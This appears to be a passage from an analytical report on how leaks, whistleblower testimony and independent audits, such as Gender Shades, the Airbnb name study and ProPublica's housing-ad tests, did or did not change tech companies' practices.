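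Staff protest mattered in both cases because Google needed its engineers to build Maven's software and Dragonfly's search engine, and they could refuse or take jobs elsewhere. Facebook's employees had no such leverage over the feed, which was already running and brought in most of the company's revenue. Their unhappiness after the Files also faded fairly fast. The share who reported optimism fell by 10 percentage points in the first weeks, but within a couple of months questions about pay had overtaken questions about society at the company's weekly meeting, Fox Business reports. On November 18 the most popular question was whether raises would keep up with inflation.

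Google could also give up both projects without affecting its main business. Maven was worth millions of dollars to a company with revenue of more than $100 billion a year, although executives had hoped it would lead to larger military contracts. Dragonfly had no users, and Google had not run a search engine in mainland China since 2010. The decisions were also easier to reverse than they looked. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its AI principles.

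### Meta's income from scam advertising

The 2025 leak concerned advertising, Meta's main source of revenue. In November and December, Reuters published a series based on internal documents from the previous four years. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the series. Meta had estimated in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, and declined to give a corrected one.

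Meta banned suspicious advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other likely scammers more for ads, which discouraged some and brought in extra money from the rest. In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not supposed to take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit. According to a 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, and staff expected that to exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement.

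In the second half of 2024, a Meta team cut the share of the company's ad revenue from China that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. The documents link the decision to a change of strategy and to "follow-up from Zuck". Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

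The most effective fix Meta's staff identified was verifying every advertiser's identity. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%, and the company decided to do it only where the law required. Taiwan required it in 2024, with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed Meta's profit there, and Meta rushed to comply. Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. But its systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, which recovered much of the revenue.

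Meta's known responses to the stories themselves were small. It removed two accounts that Reuters had flagged. It also took down its public directory of advertising partners, some of which had offered to run banned ads, and put the program under review. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half, but most of that fall came before the first story.

Authorities responded faster than Meta. Two US senators asked the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, though according to the documents the SEC was already looking into financial scam ads on Meta's platforms. In December the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, citing the reporting. The European Commission sent Meta a formal request for information, and Singapore demanded an explanation and said it would widen its verification rules. By the end of 2025 none of these steps had forced a change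 to the advertising system as a whole.

### Whether embarrassment is what works

| What the leak exposed | How far the change went | Did anyone measure its effect? | Has it lasted? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's effects on teenagers: Instagram Kids | Project paused | No, the app never launched | Yes, so far | No |
| Instagram's effects on teenagers: new tools | Optional at first | Uptake of Take a Break only, and privately | Yes, and stronger since 2024 | Partly, since August 2026 |
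| XCheck | New rules for the program | Meta reported on its own progress | Unclear | No, the board's advice isn't binding |
| Feed ranking | No known change | – | – | – |
| Project Maven | Contract not renewed | Not needed | Yes, but Google dropped the wider promise on weapons | No |
| Dragonfly | Project ended | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Scam advertising | Partner directory removed, program under review | No | Unclear | Only where the law requires verification |

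Leaks can embarrass a company into better behavior only if the company cares how it looks and fixing the harm is the easiest way to look better. These cases are strong evidence that companies care how they look. Before any of the leaked research appeared, executives urged Zuckerberg to release hidden like counts because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. Their own tests had found no change in overall well-being, although some teenagers reported benefits.

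After Frances Haugen leaked internal documents, Facebook found it easier to attack her motives than to change the feed. In Japan, where Meta feared a law requiring it to verify advertisers, staff worked out which searches officials were running in its public ad library, ran the same searches, and deleted the scams they found. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the ads were also gone from the platform, which is true of the ones staff found. But a cleanup aimed at the searches officials use will make the problem look smaller than it is. Japan did not pass the law.

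Embarrassment can also get executives' attention without leading to a fix. The Markup, a news site that tracked what a panel of volunteers saw on Facebook, reported in January 2021 that the company was still recommending political groups after promising Congress it would stop. Haugen's documents show that a team began investigating the same day and that the issue went to Zuckerberg for review. Staff found that Facebook was judging groups on only their last seven days of posts, so a political group could drop off the blocked list after a quiet week. The recommendations were still appearing six months later, according to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021). Facebook said political groups made up at most 0.2% of the groups recommended to the panel.

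Cost to the company explains the results better. Google gave up Maven and Dragonfly, and Facebook paused Instagram Kids, but none of the three contributed much revenue. Facebook's response to an earlier scandal also fits. After news broke in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data, Zuckerberg apologized and the company cut off some partners' access to data. Indicator's *Why this Facebook scandal is different* contrasts that response with the company's defiance in 2021. Facebook could restrict partners' access and still earn its money from ads. The leaks led to the least change in the feed and the advertising system, which were the core of Facebook's business.

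This pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, in which cost is hard to separate from other differences. Taiwan is a cleaner comparison because the company, the harm and the available fix were the same there as in countries without a verification law. Meta verified all advertisers in Taiwan once refusing became more expensive than complying, and did so before Reuters published any of the documents.

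A leak can still put pressure on a company to change if it reaches someone with the power to penalize refusal. Haugen testified in London and Brussels while legislators were working on new rules for online platforms. A UK parliamentary committee recommended requiring companies to find and address foreseeable harms, and its chairman credited the Journal's reporting for changes of this kind. In the United States, *The Facebook Files, One year later* (Halgand-Mishra and Shultz) found several bills based on her recommendations a year after her testimony, but no new law.

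## Testimony by named whistleblowers

Frances Haugen's testimony rested on thousands of documents that other people had written. Most whistleblowers have fewer documents, so the public has to take more on trust, but a named witness can answer questions. At a Senate hearing in September 2022, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, whether he had heard Twitter mislead the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in any call or meeting. Zatko replied that he was not on the calls but had received direct briefings (Carpenter, 2022, *Why Twitter executives shouldn’t sweat a whistleblower’s Senate testimony too much*).

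Whistleblowers' accounts tend to fail in court when they don't explain how the witness knows what they allege. In 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit alleging that Meta could read encrypted WhatsApp messages, because the complaint gave too little detail about what its whistleblowers knew. The judge did not call the case frivolous and allowed the plaintiffs to refile, according to The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail*.

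When whistleblowers give their names, the company can also talk about them instead of the product. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, cited in Columbia Journalism Review, found that Twitter's reply to Zatko and Meta's reply to Haugen followed the same template and that both used the phrase "false narrative".

### Siri recordings

The disclosure that changed a company's behavior most quickly came from a whistleblower who initially withheld his name. In July 2019 The Guardian reported that Apple contractors regularly heard confidential medical information, drug deals and couples having sex. The contractors listened to a sample of recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and judged whether the user had meant to activate it and whether its response was appropriate. The anonymous contractor said Siri had often started recording by accident, according to Silicon Republic's summary of his account.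 Apple's privacy documents for consumers did not explicitly mention that people listened to the recordings.

Apple first replied that the recordings made up only 1% of Siri activations, lasted a few seconds and were not linked to users' Apple IDs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Within a week of the story, it suspended grading. On August 28, Apple announced permanent changes in *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019): it would stop keeping audio by default, use recordings only from people who opted in, and let only its own employees listen to them. Consumer Reports' *Apple Suspends Listening to Recordings of Siri Users* (2019) pointed out that Apple would still store computer-generated transcripts. Even so, the new default applied to every Siri user, and no court had ordered it.

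Grading Siri requests was easy for Apple to give up. The company earns most of its money from devices. AppleInsider's *Apple announces plans to improve Siri's privacy protections for users* quotes Apple as saying that graders had reviewed less than 0.2% of requests, and volunteers could supply enough recordings to replace those requests. Google had already changed its assistant in 2018 so that it no longer kept recordings automatically. Nobody had to prove that the grading took place, because Apple confirmed it as soon as reporters asked.

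Apple faced pressure from a regulator as well as from the Guardian's story. On August 1, the day before newspapers reported the suspension, Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings against Google over the same practice and urged the regulators responsible for Apple and Amazon to look into those companies' practices. That probably affected the timing of Apple's decision. But the Hamburg authority had taken no action against Apple, and Apple went further than a temporary pause.

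Legal consequences for the earlier recordings came more than five years after Apple changed Siri's default. The contractor, Thomas Le Bonniec, identified himself in a May 2020 letter to European data protection authorities, complaining that Apple had faced no consequences. In January 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action by US users over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation in October 2025, after a French human rights group filed a complaint based on Le Bonniec's account.

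### Zhang, Zatko and Baig

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook who found politicians using fake accounts and pages to manufacture support. Facebook fired her in September 2020, and the following April she went public in The Guardian's *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens* (2021). The newspaper had seen internal documents on more than 30 cases in 25 countries. Facebook moved quickly when manipulation affected the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or Poland, and slowly or not at all in many poorer countries. In Honduras it took almost a year to remove a network of fake pages that praised the president. Facebook disputed Zhang's account of its priorities and said it had taken down more than 100 such networks worldwide.

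Zhang got one fairly quick result. In October 2020 Facebook removed a large network linked to Azerbaijan's ruling party, less than a month after BuzzFeed News published parts of her farewell memo and more than a year after she first reported the activity. Removing a network that an employee has already found takes little work. Giving Honduras the same attention as the United States would require more staff indefinitely, and there is no public evidence that Facebook made that change because of her.

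In October 2021, Sophie Zhang testified to a UK parliamentary committee examining a draft online safety law. Her testimony is transcribed in *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament* (Hendrix, 2021). Committee member Dean Russell asked whether Facebook would have acted overnight if it had been liable for the harm. "Potentially," Zhang replied, but that would depend on the form of liability and on enforcement. She noted that the bill dealt with harm in the United Kingdom. Most of the cases she had documented were elsewhere, so even a strong British regulator would have had little reason to pursue them.

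Zatko took his complaint to authorities with more direct power over Twitter, which had hired him in November 2020 and fired him in January 2022. That July his lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal group, wrote to the FTC, the Justice Department and the SEC alleging "extreme, egregious deficiencies" in every area he had overseen. The complaint also accused Twitter of putting growth ahead of fighting spam while some employees stood to earn $10 million bonuses for increasing daily users, according to *Whistleblower alleges Twitter deceived regulators on security and spam* (Zahn and Katersky, 2022). In a statement reproduced by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Twitter called his account "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" and his timing opportunistic. Elon Musk was then trying to get out of buying the company, and his lawyers had subpoenaed Zatko.

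The FTC seemed well placed to act because its 2010 settlement with Twitter had led to an order requiring a comprehensive security program. In a letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2022) reminded regulators of that requirement. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2022) also urged the agency to investigate. But a former SEC lawyer quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Twitter misled U.S. regulators on hackers, spam, whistleblower says*, a Reuters story, said that Twitter's risk depended on whether documents showed "knowing or reckless misleading" of investors or regulators.

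No authority has announced a penalty based on Zatko's complaint. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and soon cut about half the staff, so any later change in the company's security would be very hard to trace to Zatko.

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, warned his superiors, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, tipped off the SEC and filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. Meta fired him in early 2025, and he sued that September, as Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports. According to Schneier's *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, Baig alleged that hackers took over about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day in 2022, and that by 2024 such takeovers were locking as many as 400,000 users a day out of their accounts. He also alleged that Meta's failure to fix security flaws violated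 its 2019 settlement with the FTC.

Meta said that it had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. The dates don't settle the dispute. Baig lost his job less than two months after telling Zuckerberg about the SEC tip, which looks bad for Meta. But CyberScoop reports that the company had given him a verbal warning in November 2024, before he told Zuckerberg. Baig says he had been raising the security problems internally well before the warning.

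Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge dismissed Baig's suit in March 2026 but allowed him to refile it. He had sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or violations of SEC rules. The judge found that Baig had not adequately alleged that his reports concerned either. The ruling therefore did not decide whether WhatsApp was as insecure as he claimed, and no public evidence connects any change in the app to his complaint.

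### Arturo Béjar's warnings

Arturo Béjar offered more than the other three whistleblowers because he had survey data on a specific harm and a detailed, inexpensive proposal for reducing it. He led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team after his teenage daughter and her friends began receiving unwanted sexual advances on social media.

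*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023) describes his discovery that almost all of his old team's work had disappeared. One of the lost tools had asked teenagers what had happened, how they felt and how strong the feeling was, and then offered help. At first only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions. After staff tested the wording with teenagers and covered more kinds of problem, 82% did.

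On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other senior leaders about the gap between what users experienced and what Meta measured. In Instagram's surveys, 51% of users said they had a negative experience each week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it removed, or about two in every 10,000 users with a negative experience. Meta's public statistics focused on posts that broke its rules, so they missed most of these experiences. Béjar had learned in his earlier job that well over 90% of the problems people reported did not violate any policy.

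The email also said that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the previous seven days. Instagram's researchers later revised that to 13%, a correction Béjar disclosed in his testimony. The survey behind the 13% covered roughly 238,000 users, The Record reported, which still made it much stronger evidence than the Instagram research in the Facebook Files, where the best-known figure came from about 150 girls. But a large sample can't fix every problem with self-reporting, and the 13% combines crude messages from classmates with approaches by adult strangers.

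Béjar says that Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter but proposed nothing. Adam Mosseri asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar left Instagram soon afterward and did not go public until 2023, when government investigators subpoenaed him to testify about his emails and he concluded that nothing had changed.

At a Senate hearing that November, he said the features Meta built in response to public outcry were "kind of a placebo", Michigan Public reported. He asked for a button that teenagers could use to mark a message as unwanted contact, with reasons in their own language, such as "It's gross". He also wanted companies to survey teenagers regularly and publish the results every quarter. He argued that these changes would not require much new infrastructure or significantly affect profits.

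Béjar was probably right about the cost of building the survey. But it would also have required Meta to publish, every quarter, the percentage of children who had received sexual advances on its apps. Unlike Apple's change to Siri, which ended an embarrassment, the survey would have embarrassed Meta repeatedly.

Meta replied to Béjar's testimony that surveys like his had already led it to add features such as warnings on hurtful comments. In January 2024 it addressed his main concern more directly by blocking, by default, messages to younger teenagers from anyone they didn't follow or weren't otherwise connected to. His testimony may have contributed to this change, but so may several other events. Dozens of states had sued Meta in October 2023, New Mexico had sued in December, and Zuckerberg was due before the Senate within days. Senators also cited Béjar in support of the Kids Online Safety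 Act, a bill requiring platforms to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year.

### Testing Instagram's safety tools

Béjar then tested Instagram's safety features himself in March 2025, and again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research center. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes the method. The researchers started with 53 items on Meta's list of safety announcements, then excluded two for methodological reasons and four that were not mainly about safety. For the other 47, they created accounts posing as teenagers, parents and people trying to contact teenagers, and checked whether each tool did what Meta had promised.

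Tools received a red rating if they no longer existed or if a tester could get around them in less than three minutes. A yellow rating meant the tool worked but had a serious limitation, such as being off by default. Thirty tools were red, nine were yellow and eight were green. Hidden Words, which is supposed to filter out offensive comments and messages, let through an insult that one test account sent to another.

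The most alarming result was that in March an adult account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this before the report came out in September, though the messages from the test remained. It isn't clear whether Meta learned of the problem from the testers or found it independently.

In the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*, Meta said that the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts". It objected, for example, that Take a Break had become part of other features. Calling the tool discontinued was indeed misleading, because Instagram had turned the reminders on by default a year earlier. Counting tools also gives a minor reminder the same weight as private accounts. The groups behind the report were campaigning for new laws, although Cybersecurity for Democracy did not endorse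 any. However, Reuters confirmed some of the findings itself, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*.

Meta's more important reply was that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive material, had fewer unwanted approaches and used Instagram less at night. It gave the BBC no figures. The claim could be true even if most of the tools were broken, because a few strong default settings might account for nearly all of the benefit. The tests can't show whether it is true, because they measured whether the tools worked, not how often teenagers came to harm. Fairplay acknowledges that limit and asked Meta to publish survey data that would help answer the question.

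Some of the same researchers tested 86 features on four platforms in 2026, this time leaving out parental controls. Duffy reports that Instagram's failure rate was 66%, compared with 73% for Snapchat, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. After years of whistleblower disclosures, Instagram was not clearly ahead of its rivals. The criteria had changed since 2025, so these figures can't be used to tell whether Instagram improved overall. Its block on adults starting conversations with teenagers now worked, but an adult could still reply freely if a teenager wrote first. The testers could not trigger the warning on bullying comments, the kind of feature Meta had credited to its surveys. Instagram said the warning was not designed to appear between users who follow each other.

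Laura Edelson, who led the 2026 study, said her main lesson was that making the safest experience the default works very well (Northeastern University, *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*). Instagram's private accounts for teenagers were among the successes.

### When testimony is enough

| Whistleblower | Specific practice? | Cheap remedy? | Supporting documents? | Recipient able to compel a change? | What followed |
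|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Bonniec (Siri) | Yes | Yes | Not needed, as Apple confirmed it | No | Default change |
| Zhang | Yes, in each country | Only for individual networks | Yes | Not for most of the countries | One network removed quickly |
| Zatko | No, nearly all of Twitter's security | No | Some | Yes | No documented change |
| Baig | Yes, mainly account takeovers | Unclear | Mostly not public | Yes, but none is known to have acted | No documented change |
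| Béjar | Yes | Cheap to build, embarrassing to publish | Yes | Not through the Senate hearing | Related default change, cause unclear |

Apple changed Siri without an order because the contractor had described one practice that the company could easily stop. The FTC could enforce an existing order against Twitter, but Zatko's complaint covered so much that nobody could have fixed it all in a month, and investigators would have needed a long time just to check it. Béjar made a narrow request and had the data to support it, but the senators who heard him could not require Meta to grant it. Five cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters, but they suggest that legal power matters most when the company would rather not change.

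A more skeptical view is that testimony rarely changes a company right away and matters mainly as evidence in a later case. Béjar's experience fits this view. By August 2026 he was a "linchpin witness" in the states' lawsuit against Meta, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), and Meta accepted binding limits that month. His Senate testimony may have added little to the legal case, because investigators had already questioned him about emails recording what he had told Meta's leaders in 2021. The emails were valuable because they dated from before anyone was trying to win a lawsuit.

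Siri is a clear exception, and Zhang's memo probably hastened the removal of the Azerbaijani network. But the skeptics have the stronger argument about harms that a company has reason to leave alone. Change can also come too late for the people affected, since a 13-year-old who answered Instagram's survey in 2021 was an adult by the time Meta settled.

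## Audits by academics and journalists

Outside audits are easier to check than testimony, but few people repeat them, and those who do often change the test. Béjar's collaborators, for example, tested Instagram's safety tools differently in 2025 and 2026. The 2018 facial-analysis audit is much better evidence because two researchers repeated it with the same photographs.

### A test with 1,270 politicians

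The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini told Congress that facial-analysis software had once failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). For *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Each product guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. The companies sold these products to software developers, who sent in photographs and received labels, so the researchers could run their test as ordinary customers.

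Buolamwini and Gebru needed new photographs because the existing test sets were badly unbalanced. In one US government set, nearly 80% of the people had lighter skin. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the skin-color range. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

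In spring 2017 the three products labeled between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, but their accuracy varied widely between groups. None of them got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, while the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, so the researchers checked the South African portraits separately. These were sharp and evenly lit, and included people with both lighter and darker skin, but the errors followed the same pattern.

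Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed. This gave the companies about seven weeks before The New York Times published the results, with names, on February 9, 2018. The researchers borrowed the procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the manufacturer before telling the public. They did not give anyone the set of photographs.

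### What happened to the companies they named

IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. On August 21, 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in February 2018? | Spring 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
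| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.50% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.37% | Unknown |

The named companies' average error fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. The unnamed companies averaged 26.9% in August 2018, close to where the named ones had started.

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, but they can't have improved by much. To match the named companies' average drop in error, they would have needed an average error of about 49% in 2017, which is close to random guessing. A general improvement in the technology therefore can't easily explain the whole difference.

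The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only five companies, and the researchers did not assign them to the two groups at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly responded to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for a company under no pressure. IBM's 66 days also seem short for collecting new data and retraining a commercial product, so IBM may have started its update before the notice arrived.

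The retest was useful for checking IBM's figures. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the benchmark, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer, as a developer who used only the label would have done.

A more serious worry is that the companies may have tuned their products to the test. They didn't have the photographs, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set from public websites. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provides a partial check. In October 2019 it tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities. In classifying gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft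 and 0.5 for Amazon, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai. The improvements therefore carried over to new faces, though celebrities are an easy case if a product was trained on other pictures of them.

The improvements did not carry over to guessing people's ages, where Microsoft's and Amazon's products had gaps of about 29 points and darker-skinned women again fared worst. Clarifai's gap was only 11 points, but its product was less accurate overall. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that auditors test in public. Some of the earlier authors also question whether guessing gender was worth improving, since a tool that sorts everyone into two categories can harm transgender people even when its errors are rare.

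Still, the audit very probably led the companies to improve their products sooner. It helped that the fix was good for business. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points as the products got better at recognizing darker-skinned women, and no company had to give up revenue. Naming three competitors at once probably added pressure, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse than its rivals in the next test.

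### Amazon's reply and its pause on police sales

Amazon responded with much more hostility to the findings about its software in January 2019. *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, published the next day by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called them "misleading". AWS argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, while police used facial recognition, which matches a face to a person. It also said they had tested an outdated version of the software, which AWS had significantly improved in November. In its own test of more than 12,000 images, AWS found no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups.

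Facial analysis and facial recognition are different tasks, and a bad score on one doesn't establish a bad score on the other. But tests of 189 recognition algorithms, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in December 2019, showed similar problems. For many of the algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The tests did not include Amazon's product, because AWS said that nobody could download it for testing outside its own cloud.

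Amazon's internal test also offers limited reassurance, because AWS did not publish the images or report a separate result for Black women, the group at issue. Amazon's complaint that the researchers had tested an outdated version was fair by January, but they had tested what Amazon was selling in August. If Amazon did fix the problem in November, it did so before the audit named the company. It was already under pressure by then. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union had used Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition product, to compare members of Congress with police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them.

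On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. Groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it. Amazon did not explain the timing (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). Earlier that week, IBM had said it was leaving the facial recognition business, and Microsoft made its own commitment on police sales on June 11.

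The audits helped make this decision possible, but they are unlikely to have been the immediate cause. Amazon had known about the error rates for well over a year. It announced the decision during nationwide protests, 16 days after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. The ACLU (2020) pointed to its own two-year campaign, which began when it revealed that Amazon was selling the technology to police.

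Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" in May 2021 (Dastin, 2021, Reuters). It is hard to tell how complete the pause has been. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of a project using Rekognition, and neither side would say whether it involved facial recognition (FedScoop, *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*). Critics cited by Biometric Update in 2025 said Amazon had never fully disabled the capability. The rules Amazon said it was waiting for have been slow to arrive. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, describes a new attempt to make federal agencies get explicit permission from Congress before using such systems.

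### Guests' names on Airbnb

In July 2015, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky audited Airbnb hosts by sending booking requests to about 6,400 of them in five US cities, from guest accounts that differed only in the guest's name. *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017) reported that hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from guests with distinctively Black names. Names can also suggest social class, so race may not explain the whole gap, but guests' behavior cannot explain it because the researchers assigned the names at random.

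The results circulated from early 2016. That spring, Black travelers began posting their stories of rejection under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, and one of them sued Airbnb. The company hired Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, to review its practices, and published her recommendations in September. It made all users agree to a nondiscrimination policy and promised to find another place for guests who faced discrimination. It also expanded Instant Book, which lets guests reserve without a host's approval. If a host turned someone away by claiming the dates were taken, Airbnb would block those dates for everyone else.

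Hiding names and photographs until the host had accepted would have been a more direct remedy. Airbnb declined to do this in 2016 because it considered photographs important for trust between strangers. In October 2018 it reversed its decision on photographs, and hosts now see a guest's picture only after accepting the booking. Names, the only detail the experiment had varied, stayed visible. In January 2022, after settling a lawsuit by Black residents of Oregon, Airbnb began showing hosts a guest's initials instead of a name until they confirmed the booking, but only for guests who lived in that state.

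Airbnb later took the unusual step of measuring the harm itself. Under Project Lighthouse, a program it launched in 2020 with the civil-rights group Color Of Change, outside reviewers looked at guests' names and photographs and recorded which race a host would probably perceive. Airbnb reported in *A Six-Year Update on Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination* (2022) that 94.1% of booking attempts in 2021 succeeded for guests perceived as white, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. Guests perceived as Black therefore failed to get a booking nearly one and a half times as often.

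The eight-point gap and Airbnb's figure of less than three points measure different things, so they do not show that Airbnb narrowed the gap. Airbnb's figure includes Instant Book reservations, which hosts cannot refuse, and guests with reviews from previous stays. The test accounts had no reviews. *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2020) found in experiments a gap of 19 points that shrank sharply once a guest had a single positive review. Airbnb also has no comparable figure from before 2016. It could have produced much better evidence by letting the original researchers repeat their test.

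Airbnb made real changes, and some became defaults. The company's critics could cite a number from the study that was hard to dismiss, but the guests' stories drew most of the public attention, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. As with facial analysis, the fix suited the business, because Airbnb earns a fee on each completed booking and hosts who rejected a Black guest found a replacement only about 35% of the time.

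### Housing ads on Facebook

Facebook's advertising system was harder to change. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that discriminate by race, sex, religion and other characteristics. In October 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home and excluded users with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. Facebook inferred these affinities from what users did on the site. Angwin and Parris reported in *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* (2016) that Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes.

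Two weeks later, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using these categories for housing, jobs and credit. In February 2017 it announced software to detect such ads and said it would require advertisers to certify that they were obeying the law. Anyone judging by company announcements alone would have counted this as a success.

ProPublica repeated its test that November by buying dozens of rental-housing ads and excluding groups including African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad, nearly all within minutes, according to *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* (Angwin, Tobin and Varner, 2017). Facebook called this "a failure in our enforcement" and temporarily stopped all advertisers from excluding people by ethnic affinity. The retest cost very little, and without it the public would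 probably have believed the fix worked.

From this point, legal action achieved more than further evidence did. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued Facebook in March 2018, using its own tests. In July, Facebook signed a legally binding agreement with Washington State to stop advertisers from excluding people by race and other protected characteristics. In March 2019, it settled with the Alliance, the ACLU, a labor union and other plaintiffs. The settlement required anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit in the United States to use a separate system with no targeting by age, gender or postal code. It also allowed the plaintiffs to keep testing the system, so they could check any claim by Facebook that it had solved the problem.

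Advertisers choose an audience, but Facebook decides which people in it see an ad, partly by predicting who will respond. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought ads with identical targeting and budgets to test whether Facebook's predictions skewed who saw them. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list it. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from Facebook's report of where people had seen the ad.

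Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women. Ads for jobs with taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black, and no advertiser had asked for any of these skews. Delivery was still skewed when the researchers used pictures so transparent that only software could detect them, which suggests that Facebook's system was responding to the images before users could.

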